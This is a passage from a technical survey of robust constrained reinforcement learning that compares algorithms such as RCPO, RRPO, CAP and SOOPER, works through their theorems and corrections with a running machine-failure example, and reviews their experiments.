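The choice of distance can matter as much as the radius. The usual KL set contains the distributions whose KL divergence from the nominal model is at most the radius. This divergence is infinite for any distribution that allows a transition the nominal model rules out. If a short log of slow running contains no failures, and the operator uses the observed frequency as the nominal model, the KL set contains only machines that never fail, whatever its radius. A total variation set can still include machines that fail, but it may also include physically impossible transitions, such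 as a jump across the room, and the robust policy will guard against them.

### Errors that cannot occur together

A rectangular set can make a policy too cautious because it combines the worst possibilities for every state and action, even when they cannot be true together. Suppose the machine contains one of two possible parts. With the first, a slow step fails with probability 0.005 and a fast step with probability 0.025. With the second, both fail with probability 0.015. The half-and-half policy has q = 0.015 with either part, so its cost value is 1.189 in both cases. An (s, a)-rectangular set also includes a machine with the worse figure for each speed, 0.015 for slow steps and 0.025 for fast ones. No such machine exists, but including it raises the robust cost value to 1.525, and the operator rejects a safe policy.

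Something similar happens with purely statistical errors. If the operator splits the log of 1,000 steps into 500 slow steps with 5 failures and 500 fast steps with 10, and builds a two-standard-error set for each speed, the robust cost value rises from 1.70 to 1.88. The data are the same, but the rectangular set allows both failure rates to be at the upper ends of their ranges at once, which is unlikely if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

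*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaker assumptions that still permit an efficient recursion. An s-rectangular set lets the operator specify which failure probabilities go together within a state, so the operator would list the two parts as they are and get 1.189. An s-rectangular set still treats different states separately. An r-rectangular set builds all the transition distributions from a small number of shared factors and lets only those factors vary independently, so one unknown can affect many states. Neither type is a special case of the other.

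For sets without this structure, computing the robust cost value of even one policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that rectangularity is in a certain sense the weakest assumption that makes dynamic programming possible. The same lecture notes cover some special non-rectangular sets, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many states can depart from the nominal model. These sets fit many real applications better, since a machine rarely goes wrong in every state at once, but they make the problem harder to solve.

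### RCPO

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends CPO to uncertainty sets. Its algorithm, robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), must handle two complications that do not arise in CPO.

The reward and the constraint may have different worst models. Consider a robot that earns its reward in a hazardous area. For the safety cost, the worst model is one that often carries it into the area, and for the reward, it is one that keeps it out. The worst model also depends on the policy. If the robot passes to the left of an obstacle, the most dangerous error is an unexpected drift to the right, and if it passes to the right, a drift to the left. An algorithm that finds the worst model once and then trains against it may therefore end up with a policy that is unsafe under some other model in the set. (The machine is simpler, since the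 highest failure probabilities are worst for both values under every policy.)

The theory starts from a short argument, given here for costs. Let P′ be the worst model for a new policy π′. The robust cost value of the old policy π is at least its cost value under P′, so the increase in robust cost from π to π′ is at most C_P′(π′) − C_P′(π). Both terms use the same model, so CPO's bound applies to their difference. The agent cannot find P′ before it has chosen π′, so RCPO uses the old policy's worst model instead, on the grounds that a small change of policy changes the robust value only slightly.

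Each update has two steps. RCPO first searches for the model that gives the current policy the least reward, by gradient descent on the transition probabilities, and takes a trust region step to improve the reward in that model. It then searches for the current policy's worst model for the constraint and moves to the closest policy that it predicts to meet the limit there. This is PCPO's projection with a worst-case model in place of the real environment, and it avoids CPO's difficulty of having no solution after a breach. (The published projection step also lacks the factor 1/(1−γ), as PCPO's did.)

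If the current policy meets the robust limit, the theorem of Sun and colleagues bounds the robust cost of the next one. Written for costs, it is

max C_P(π′) ≤ d + e + M/(1−γ) × [ 3L + 2γε/(1−γ) ] × √(δ/2).

With M = 1 and without e and L, the bound is the same as CPO's. δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest expected advantage, calculated here in the new policy's worst model.

The term e is the error in the search for the worst model. With finitely many states and actions, the search can make e as small as desired. For a robot, the algorithm can only search among models that a chosen formula or neural network can represent, and Sun and colleagues assume that the result is within e of the true worst case. If the search misses a dangerous model, e is large and the algorithm does not detect it.

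L is the square root of the number of actions divided by (1−γ)². It bounds how fast the robust value can change with the policy, and it accounts for the error from using the old policy's worst model in place of the new policy's. L does not vanish when the set contains only one model, so the theorem's bound is looser than CPO's even without uncertainty.

M measures how much the models differ in where the agent goes. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of discounted time the current policy spends in a state under one model to the share under another. The half-and-half machine spends 15.3% of its discounted time in the failed state if q is 0.02 and 8.3% if q is 0.01, so M is 1.85. If the set also included a machine that never fails, M would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee. Sun and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent may start in any state.

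A smaller trust region reduces everything in the bound except e, but the step would have to be tiny for the bound to be small, since the machine's bound exceeds 500 at δ = 0.01. The theorem's other half, called "reward improvement", limits how far the robust reward can fall in one update but does not guarantee that it rises. If the current policy already breaks the limit, a second theorem replaces δ with a larger term that grows with the size of the breach, as in PCPO.

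Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems with KL sets, running each algorithm five times. They compared it with PCPO, which trained on the nominal model, and with robust value iteration, which maximises the worst-case reward and ignores the constraint. In a gambling problem and on Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery squares, only RCPO met the constraint. Its reward in the gambling problem was close to that of robust value iteration, so meeting the constraint robustly reduced the reward only slightly there. On the third problem, a chain of states, all three algorithms met the constraint, but PCPO converged to a worse policy.

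They also trained neural network policies on the point-mass Gather task from the CPO experiments and perturbed the environment with Gaussian noise. RCPO earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO, and its final policy met the constraint. This is encouraging, but the theorem is about the worst model in a set, which is a harder test than random noise.

### Why strong duality fails

RCPO does not use a Lagrange multiplier. When the model is known, a multiplier is safe in theory because the lowest Lagrangian bound equals the best achievable reward. Ma, Chen and colleagues prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that this equality can fail in a robust CMDP with only two states.

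The agent starts in state A, where each step earns a reward of 1. It can stay there or try to move to state B. The move succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Each step in B earns a utility of 1, and the agent always returns from B to A. The discount factor is 0.5, and the utility value must be at least 0.1 in the worst case.

If the agent tries to move with probability g and succeeds with probability m, its reward value is 1/(0.5 + 0.25gm). The agent is always in one of the two states, so its reward and utility values add to 2 under any single model. The worst model for reward has m = 0.75, since the agent then leaves A most often, and the worst model for utility has m = 0.25. The table gives scores for three policies with a penalty λ of 2.455 per unit of missing utility, the value that gives the lowest Lagrangian bound.

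| Probability of trying to move | Worst-case reward value | Worst-case utility value | Lagrangian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best policy that meets the constraint tries to move 42% of the time and has a reward value of 1.727. The lowest Lagrangian bound is 1.755, which leaves a gap of 0.027. With a Lagrange multiplier of 2.455, either extreme policy has a higher Lagrangian value than the correct policy, and no other multiplier makes the correct policy the best.

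In the machine example with known probabilities, the two extremes and all their mixtures scored the same at the critical Lagrange multiplier, and the mixtures' reward and cost values lay on a straight line between those of the extremes. Here the agent's reward comes from one model and its utility from another, so the mixtures' values lie on a curve below the straight line between the extremes. The Lagrangian bound follows the straight line, so it is higher than the reward any policy of this kind can reach.

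The printed counterexample needs a correction. Ma and colleagues set the utility threshold to 1, which no policy can meet because the highest worst-case utility is 2/9. They then report that the constrained optimum exceeds the Lagrangian bound by 21/22, which is impossible for any maximisation problem. With a threshold of 0.1, their formulas give the values in the table, so the theorem still holds.

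An agent can close the gap if it is allowed to choose a policy at random before it starts and then keep to it. If it chooses the policy of always moving with probability 0.45, and the policy of never moving otherwise, its average reward is 1.755 and its average utility is 0.1. Ma and colleagues point out that an earlier proof of strong duality, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, relies on this kind of randomisation. However, choosing this way changes what the constraint means. In the example, the agent would never move in 55% of runs, and those runs would yield no utility.

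A positive gap does not mean every method with a multiplier fails. The machine has no gap, because the same model is worst for both reward and cost, so the robust problem reduces to an ordinary CMDP. But even where the gap is zero, a learner that follows the sum of the objective's gradient and the constraint's gradient can get stuck at a poor policy. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs an example with two models in which the gradient of the objective under one model cancels the gradient of the constraint under the other.

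### One adversary for reward and cost

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, keep the multiplier but simplify the search for the worst model. Their algorithm combines the objective and the constraints into one weighted sum and looks for the single model that makes this sum worst. It alternates between improving the policy, worsening the model and adjusting the multipliers. Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that measures step size with a divergence, such as KL divergence for probabilities.

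The error provably falls in proportion to 1/T after T iterations if the agent can compute values and gradients exactly. It falls exponentially if the objective includes a bonus for randomness, although the method then converges to the optimum of the modified problem. When the agent has to estimate everything from samples, the error falls in proportion to T^(−1/3).

The first two rates describe convergence to the optimum of the weighted sum, which may differ from the optimum of the robust CMDP. Bossens and Nitanda assume that for every model in the set some policy meets the limits by a margin, and state that this implies a zero duality gap. The assumption holds in the two-state example, since an agent that always tries to move has a utility value of at least 0.222 under every model. But with a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 for every policy under every model. No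 other multiplier gives a tighter upper bound, so the gap to the true optimum of 1.727 is larger than before.

The worst model for a weighted sum may not be the worst for the cost, so a policy can meet the limit under the model the algorithm found but break it under another model in the set.

In tests on dynamics from the uncertainty set, their practical algorithm achieved clearly higher penalised return than robust versions of earlier methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, in both the average and the worst case. Penalised return is the reward minus a penalty for constraint violations, so a high score may come from better safety or from a reward large enough to offset some violations.

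### Working without a multiplier

RRPO, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, does not use a Lagrangian. At each iteration it computes the robust value of the reward and of every constraint. If a constraint falls short by more than a tolerance, it improves that constraint and ignores the reward. If all the constraints are acceptable, it improves the reward until it matches the best value found so far, then records the policy and raises the target. The record matters because the policy tends to oscillate near the limit, and the last policy may be worse than an earlier one.

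After T iterations, the reward of the recorded policy is within

O(1/√T) + O(c)

of the best, where c is the largest total variation distance between two models in the set. The possible violation of the constraints has the same form. Training longer shrinks the first term but not the second, which was missing from the first version of the paper. Ma and colleagues added it after a discussion during peer review exposed an error in the proof, and they thank Ghosh and Kitamura for their comments.

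The correction makes the theorem much less useful for safety. For the machine's two sets, c is 0.01, and the simulation lemma's uniform bound allows an error of 0.9 in the cost value for a model error of that size. The guarantee is reassuring only when the uncertainty is already small. Ma and colleagues note that an algorithm trained on the nominal model alone should have a bound with the same kind of constant.

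RRPO's experimental results are more favourable than its theory. The experiments compared it with CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it is based on. In a grid world with a short, risky path and a longer, safe one, CRPO learned the short path, which breaks the limit when the ground is slippery, and RRPO learned the long one. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley without driving too fast, both algorithms reached the goal, but RRPO incurred much less cost when gravity was raised from 0.0025 to 0.003. On the half-cheetah with a limit on energy use, a robust method without constraints earned the most reward but broke the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than a robust primal–dual method.

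*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the fair objection that results of this kind usually count iterations but not the data each iteration needs. Ma and colleagues do estimate the data needed for one type of set. Apart from the constant term, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε² iterations with about 1/ε² samples each, so halving the error requires sixteen times as much data.

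### The epigraph method and its correction

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues had proposed a different way to do without a multiplier. Their method guesses a target for the reward and looks for the policy that minimises the largest shortfall, counting both the amount by which the robust reward misses the target and the amount by which each robust cost exceeds its limit. If some policy has no shortfall at all, the target is achievable and the method raises it. Otherwise it lowers it. Halving the interval each time quickly locates the highest achievable target, which is 9.93 for the machine with errors of up to 0.005. (The name comes from optimisation theory, where the epigraph of a function is the region above its graph.)

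The method finds the policy for a given target by repeatedly taking a gradient step on whichever shortfall is currently largest. It never adds conflicting gradients, so it avoids the trap described above. The 2024 paper claimed that the method would find a policy within ε of the best after roughly 1/ε⁴ robust evaluations, which would have made it the first algorithm with such a guarantee.

The claim was wrong, and the current version of the paper opens with an erratum stating that the proof contains an error and the main result is incorrect. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two possible models. A policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum, so every small change makes it worse, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Gradient steps that start at the poor policy stay close to it. The search over targets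 is still sound, but it needs a reliable way to find the best policy for each target, which gradient steps do not provide in general.

They also prove that no efficient repair can work in every case unless P = NP. Finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even when the set is (s, a)-rectangular and finite, which makes the robust values of any given policy easy to compute. Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard problem from logic, as a choice of policy. The hardness comes from combining constraints with model uncertainty, since linear programming solves an ordinary CMDP efficiently and a rectangular robust MDP without constraints is also tractable. With a single cost and a rectangular set, the operator can at least check whether the limit is achievable by using the robust Bellman recursion to find the lowest possible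 robust cost value.

This result casts doubt on a guarantee by Ganguly and colleagues. Their algorithm minimises the larger of a scaled-down objective and the worst constraint violation, without searching over targets. They claim that it finds a policy that meets every limit and is within ε of the best in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², provided that the best policy meets the limits by a known margin. For common rectangular sets, each iteration takes little computation, so the algorithm would apparently solve an NP-hard problem efficiently. Ghosh is an author of both papers.

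These algorithms can be useful even though the problem is hard in the worst case. On small random problems with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found policies that met the limits at low cost, while the Lagrangian methods failed to do so in some settings. Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm also found policies within the limits, and on four test problems it ran about two to four times faster than the epigraph method at a discount factor of 0.9. An algorithm that gets stuck may miss a good policy, but it need not lead to an unsafe machine, because an operator can compute the final policy's robust cost and reject the policy if that cost exceeds the limit.

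Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also identify cases in which gradient steps do find the best policy. This happens if each policy has only one worst model, because gradients from different worst models then cannot conflict. For a single cost, one can ensure this by penalising the imaginary adversary for each departure from the nominal model, for example in proportion to the KL divergence. The adversary then chooses unlikely transitions only when they raise the cost enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalised problem is easier to solve, but the algorithm no longer checks the limit against the full cost under every model in the set.

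## Penalising uncertainty and keeping a safe policy in reserve

Most of the methods so far are designed to produce a final policy that meets the limit, but they allow some breaches during training. LAMBDA, for example, finished within the limit on all six tasks but had accidents while it learned. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a factory floor every policy, including the first, has to meet the limit.

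A third approach addresses this stricter requirement by adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the agent's model is unsure. The agent also keeps a known safe policy ready to take over before it risks exceeding the limit.

### A penalty for each uncertain step

Let ε(s, a) be the total variation distance between the nominal model's distribution of next states and the real one. The uniform bound applied the largest such error to every step. The simulation lemma also allows a separate correction for each step of a simulated run. By the same argument as before, with c_max again the largest cost of a single step, that correction is at most

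γ ε(s, a) c_max / (1−γ).

The corrections add up over a run in the same way as costs, so the agent can treat them as an extra cost. The true cost value C(π) is at most the nominal model's value of

c(s, a) + γ ε(s, a) c_max / (1−γ).

If this penalised value is within the limit d, so is the true one.

For the half-and-half machine, with a nominal q of 0.015 and an error of up to 0.005, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.005 × 10 = 0.045 per working step. A failed machine needs no penalty, because the operator knows that it stays failed. The penalty totals 0.397 over the model's 8.81 discounted working steps, which raises the predicted cost value from 1.189 to 1.586. This bound is slightly higher than the true worst case of 1.525 because, like the uniform bound, it overstates how much a failure adds to the future cost.

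The penalised problem contains only one model, so it is an ordinary CMDP. If it is finite, linear programming can solve it without searching for a worst model. However, the penalty makes the policy somewhat more cautious than the exact worst case requires. With errors of up to 0.005 at both speeds, the best policy that meets the penalised constraint runs fast on 23% of steps, compared with 31% for the exact worst case and 81% when the probabilities are known.

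### CAP

The operator still has to put a number on ε(s, a). Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive one from the data. For a finite problem with S states and A actions, their algorithm, CAP, replaces ε(s, a) with

√( S ln(4SA/δ) / (8 n(s, a)) ),

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. They prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy that meets the limit under the penalised cost also meets it in reality. Multiplying the number inside the logarithm by K extends the guarantee to all the policies of K training episodes.

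These penalties are very large. With 500 logged steps at each speed and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an error of 0.054 for the machine, more than ten times the 0.005 assumed above. The penalised cost value of slow running is then 5.26, so no policy passes. The operator would need about 30,000 steps at each speed for even slow running to pass. The formula must hold for every possible transition probability, including those near one half, which are the hardest to estimate, so the error it gives is no smaller when failures are rare, as they are here. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical penalty can leave the problem without a solution.

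In practice, CAP uses a penalty of κ/√n(s, a) and adjusts κ after every episode:

κ ← max( 0, κ + α (measured cost − d) ).

The penalty grows if the last policy's cost exceeded the limit, making the next policy more cautious, and shrinks if the cost was below the limit. Ma and colleagues call this a proportional–integral controller, though the rule they give has only the integral term. The rule resembles a Lagrange multiplier update, except that κ weights uncertainty instead of cost.

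The adjustment makes CAP usable but loses the guarantee, because κ rises only after a breach. The feedback is also noisy when it comes from a single episode, as in the larger experiments. The half-and-half machine is within the limit on average, but about 24% of its runs have a cost above 1.4 and would raise κ, while the rest would lower it.

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 random grid worlds, collecting 500 new steps of data before each of 30 updates. CAP never broke the limit, and its reward came close to that of a planner that knew the true dynamics. Without a penalty, the algorithm reached the planner's reward but broke the limit more often than any other version. Fixed values of κ led to more violations and less reward than CAP, apparently because a value that suited one world was too weak or too strong for another.

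They then replaced the counts with neural networks for two harder tasks, a half-cheetah with a speed limit and a car that must drive from images without skidding. For the half-cheetah, the penalty is the largest amount of noise that any network in an ensemble predicts, which is strictly a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. For the car, the penalty is the disagreement between networks. The table compares CAP with two model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

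| Task and cost limit | Method | Episodes | Final reward | Final cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, 152 | CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 203 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| Car racing, 0 | CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 |

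On the half-cheetah, CAP was safer per episode as well as in total. In car racing, it broke the limit in nearly half its episodes, almost as often as FOCOPS, and had fewer violations in total mainly because it needed less training. A limit of zero is an extreme case, because if the car has never skidded, there is no data on what makes it skid.

### Handing over to a safe policy

CAP penalises the cost of the policy that explores, so each new policy has to pass the test before it runs. SOOPER, the algorithm Wendl, As and colleagues present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with a policy already known to be safe, though it may earn little reward. The agent may explore as it likes, provided that the safe policy could still take over and finish the episode within the limit. SOOPER therefore penalises the cost of the safe policy instead.

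SOOPER assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. After n episodes the agent has a nominal model μₙ(s, a) and an uncertainty σₙ(s, a) for each prediction. The set of plausible models contains every function that stays within βₙσₙ of μₙ and also satisfies the corresponding condition from every earlier episode. The set can therefore only shrink. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1−δ, the true f belongs to the set after every episode and for all states and actions. (Whether neural networks satisfy this condition is a separate question.)

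The pessimistic cost value of the safe policy is its highest cost value under any model in the set. Finding that maximum is impractical for a robot, so SOOPER uses a penalised cost in the nominal model. It defines

Q(s, a) = the expected discounted sum of c + λ‖σₙ‖,

for a run that starts in state s with action a and then follows the safe policy. ‖σₙ‖ is the overall size of the model's uncertainty at each step. Before each action, the agent checks whether

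(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

If so, it takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the machine's safe policy is slow running, and both failure probabilities may be off by 0.005. Slow running has a penalised cost value of 1.239. One fast step followed by slow running has a value of

0.045 + 0.9 × (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1.239) = 1.317,

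which is below 1.4, so the agent runs the machine fast.

### The safety theorem and its penalty coefficient

Theorem 1 of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1−δ, every episode run under this rule meets the limit on expected cost. The theorem needs a calibrated model and four further assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere. (They say that this can be relaxed somewhat.)
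- The dynamics, reward and cost change at a limited rate as the state and action change, and the agent knows those limits.
- The dynamics have a known bound on their complexity, measured with a kernel, a function that describes how similar two situations are. This allows data from one situation to inform predictions about another.
- The safe policy meets the limit under every model in the initial set. In the real environment, its cost value is no higher in any state than that of the best policy within the limit.

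The theorem also specifies the penalty coefficient,

λ = C̄ × γ/(1−γ) × (1 + √m) β/σ,

where m is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and C̄ is the larger of c_max and the kernel's upper bound. This is the penalty from the simulation lemma in another form. If two bell curves have the same width σ and their centres are a distance Δ apart, they differ by at most Δ/σ of probability, so an error in the predicted state, divided by σ, takes the place of ε(s, a).

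In a plausible case, a small vehicle has six state variables, the discount factor is 0.99, β = 2, C̄ = 1, and the noise is 0.1 in units where each variable typically varies by about 1. Then λ is 99 × 3.45 × 20, or about 6,830. If the model's uncertainty is only 0.01, the penalty is 68 per step, although the maximum safety cost per step is 1. The safe policy would fail the check at once, and the agent would never explore. To keep the penalty below 0.1 per step, λ would have to be below 10, nearly 700 times smaller than the theorem requires. Less noise makes λ even larger, because even a small shift in a precise prediction brings the total variation distance close to its maximum.

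In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, and the theorem does not cover a coefficient chosen this way. The paper does not give the value used in the main experiments, so readers cannot compare it directly with the formula. When they varied λ on a cart-pole swing-up task, larger values kept the cost within the limit more consistently but earned less reward.

### When good luck hides the risk

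Theorem 1 has a more basic problem, which the machine example illustrates. After one fast step, the machine has a 98% chance of still working. If it is working, the agent has incurred no cost, and the check for another fast step gives 0.9 × 1.317 = 1.186, which is again below 1.4. The figure is lower still at the following step. The agent therefore runs fast for as long as the machine works, and switches to the safe policy only after a failure, when that policy can no longer help. The expected cost is 1.525 if the nominal model is right and 1.837 if a fast step fails with probability 0.025, both of which exceed the limit.

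The same problem arises even if the operator knows both failure probabilities exactly. It can also arise in systems with more than two states. With Gaussian noise, for example, a large enough disturbance can push the machine past a point from which it cannot recover.

The rule counts the costs that have occurred but not the risks the agent has already taken. A run that has been lucky so far therefore appears to have its whole allowance left, but the constraint applies to the average over all runs. The proof correctly shows that, at each step, one more exploratory action followed by the safe policy has an expected cost below d. It then applies this bound to only the runs in which the safe policy takes over at the next step, but in most of those something has just gone wrong, so their average cost is higher. The argument works if the environment has no randomness.

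The identity of Kakade and Langford suggests a repair. The agent can charge itself for each exploratory action when it takes it, by starting from the safe policy's pessimistic cost value V(s₀) and adding

γᵗ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ]

at every step. The safe policy takes over before the total would reach d. For the machine, the total starts at 1.239 and reaches 1.317 after one fast step and 1.388 after two. A third fast step would raise it above 1.4, so the agent switches to slow running. If further data removed all doubt about the probabilities, the agent could take 11 fast steps, with a true expected cost of 1.35.

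The published rule should be least reliable when costs come from rare and irreversible events such as the machine's failure. In many of the tasks in the SOOPER experiments, by contrast, a robot incurs costs repeatedly, for example for each step it spends in a hazard zone, so a risky policy soon builds up a cost that the rule counts.

### Learning in a simulation that stops

The exploring policy learns from simulated runs in the nominal model, where it can safely try dangerous behaviour. Each run ends when the safe policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would earn from that state onwards. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch when it can earn more without it.

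This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, so any standard algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier. Wendl and colleagues tested a version in which the simulated runs did not stop. The agent kept incurring high costs on the pole task and a simulated race car, because nothing in its training indicated when the safe policy would interrupt it.

A cautious agent can also get stuck. If it tries only behaviour that it already knows to be safe, it may never collect the data that would show a better policy to be safe too. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

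(γᵗ λ_explore + √γᵗ λ_expand) ‖σₙ‖.

The first part rewards the agent for learning about promising behaviour, and the second for enlarging the set of behaviour it can show to be safe. The second part's weight shrinks more slowly. After 20 steps with γ = 0.9, it is 0.35, compared with 0.12 for the first.

The second theorem concerns cumulative regret, the total reward the agent loses over N episodes compared with always using the best policy within the limit. The bound is of order

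Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ is the most that the agent's observations could reveal about the dynamics, and itself grows with N. The proof divides the loss into two parts. Some reward is lost because the safe policy takes over unnecessarily, and some because the agent plans with an imperfect model. Both parts shrink as the model's uncertainty does. The average loss per episode goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is true of very smooth dynamics but is a demanding condition otherwise. The theorem also repeats the claim that every episode meets the limit, which depends on Theorem 1.

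### Experiments with SOOPER

The main simulated experiments used five tasks: a robot that has to reach goals among obstacles, a race car, a pole on a cart, and two walking robots. Wendl and colleagues trained each safe policy in a simulator that differed from the test environment. For example, they varied the pole's length and the motor's strength. The race car's training simulator ignored how the tyres interact with the ground.

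Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with CRPO, a primal–dual method, and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also hands over to a backup policy. All the methods started from the same safe policy. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 runs, and each experiment was repeated with five random seeds. SOOPER was the only method whose highest measured cost stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the limit. The benefit of learning depended on the task. For the robot among obstacles, the methods' final rewards were roughly two to four times that of the initial policy, while for the walking humanoid there was almost nothing to gain.

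In a harder version of the pole task, the agent saw only three successive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. SOOPER learned its dynamics model from the output of an image network that Wendl and colleagues had pretrained under different dynamics. SOOPER came close to the best possible reward, and the project page for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that no other method met the limit throughout training.

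In the next experiment, Wendl and colleagues replaced the simulator with 2 million transitions collected from an easier obstacle task. They trained a cautious policy on this data without further interaction with the environment. Starting from this policy, SOOPER earned more reward than the other methods and stayed within the limit.

SOOPER also trained a policy on a real remote-controlled car. The policy steered the car 60 times a second towards a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The initial policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. Over about 100 rounds of training, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward, and the average cost over five repetitions stayed within the limit throughout. In a second version, the initial policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions, or about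 ten minutes of driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit.

These results are more convincing than the theorem. The car in particular had delays and disturbances that nobody had designed for the experiment. In simulation, SOOPER also stayed safe when Wendl and colleagues violated the assumption about the noise by adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1.

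### What related methods assume

For finite problems, *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2022) combines an exploration bonus with a cautious version of the constraint. The algorithm does not break the limit while it learns, and the reward it loses over K episodes grows roughly as S√(AK). But the problem must be small enough for the agent to list every state.

ActSafe, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), uses a calibrated model for continuous problems. It plans with optimistic assumptions about the unknown dynamics, to explore, but pessimistic ones about the safety constraint. According to Wendl and colleagues, ActSafe guarantees safety and a near-optimal final policy but explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly before it reaches that policy. SOOPER's single objective is meant to avoid this poor performance.

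SPiDR (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) aims to use a simulator to train a policy that is safe the first time it runs on a real robot. It trains the policy on many randomly altered versions of the simulator and, as Wendl and colleagues describe it, adds a penalty to the cost where those versions predict different next states. SPiDR therefore suits an agent that needs a fallback policy, and Wendl and colleagues used it to produce the initial policies for their five simulated tasks.

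Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, make almost the opposite assumptions. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, is given exactly where each action leads, but not which states are safe or how much reward they give. The agent starts in a set of safe states and takes noisy measurements as it moves. The algorithm is also given a limit on how quickly safety can change with distance. For example, if a state is at least 3 units above the safety threshold, and safety changes by at most 1 unit per metre, then every state within 3 metres is safe. Before the agent enters a new state, the algorithm also checks that the agent can get there and back through safe states.

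The resulting guarantee is stricter than a limit on average cost, because with probability at least 1−δ the agent never enters an unsafe state. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs little enough computation to run on a planetary rover. It estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements, and the time to process a new measurement does not depend on how many came before, whereas with a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On grid worlds and real data about Martian terrain, Murali and colleagues report no violations and nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian process method found. However, CoLSAFE-MDP could not help with the machine, because the operator does not know its transition probabilities.

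### Where the safe policy comes from

SOOPER assumes that the operator already has what they most want, a policy that is safe in the real environment. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one of the machine's speeds has a failure probability of 0.01 and the other 0.03, and the operator does not know which is which. Any fixed mixture of the two speeds then has a failure probability of at least 0.02 in one of the two cases, and so a cost value of at least 1.525, so the operator cannot choose a first policy that is sure to meet the limit.

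Tian and colleagues at Texas A&M University show that, in finite problems, the safety guarantee depends on whether the agent knows a safe policy. If it knows a policy that stays within the limit by some margin, it can avoid all violations with high probability, and the reward it loses over K episodes grows only as √K. If it knows only that such a policy exists, the amount of violation is guaranteed to be bounded, but not zero.

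Wendl and colleagues reply that the safe policy can come from old data or a simulator and need not perform well. They trained three initial policies for the obstacle task that differed in caution and initial reward, and SOOPER reached a similar final performance from each without breaking the limit. In another experiment, they halved the size of the goal and compared SOOPER, whose backup was a policy trained on the larger goal, with SAILR, whose backup was a hand-written braking rule. With both methods, the exploring policy started from the trained one. The braking rule kept the robot within the limit, but the agent learned more slowly than with SOOPER. When the exploring policy started from scratch, the agent failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

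Old data are available only if someone has already run the system, and they provide little information about untried behaviour. This is acceptable for the machine, because a log of slow running is enough to establish that slow running is safe. It is harder for a robot that explores, because its safe policy may have to take over in states that are missing from the log. The penalty is meant to cover these states, but it works only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high there.

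A simulator can cover those situations, but the operator then needs an upper bound on how far it differs from reality. If the operator assumes a failure probability of at most 0.015 for slow running, but the true value is 0.02, slow running has a cost value of 1.525 and the agent has no safe policy to return to. In the simulated experiments, the researchers chose the mismatch themselves and could make the initial policy cautious enough to allow for it. Outside such experiments, the operator can check the bound only by running the real system, so the first run has to rely on an unchecked bound.

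## How tight the bounds are and what caution costs

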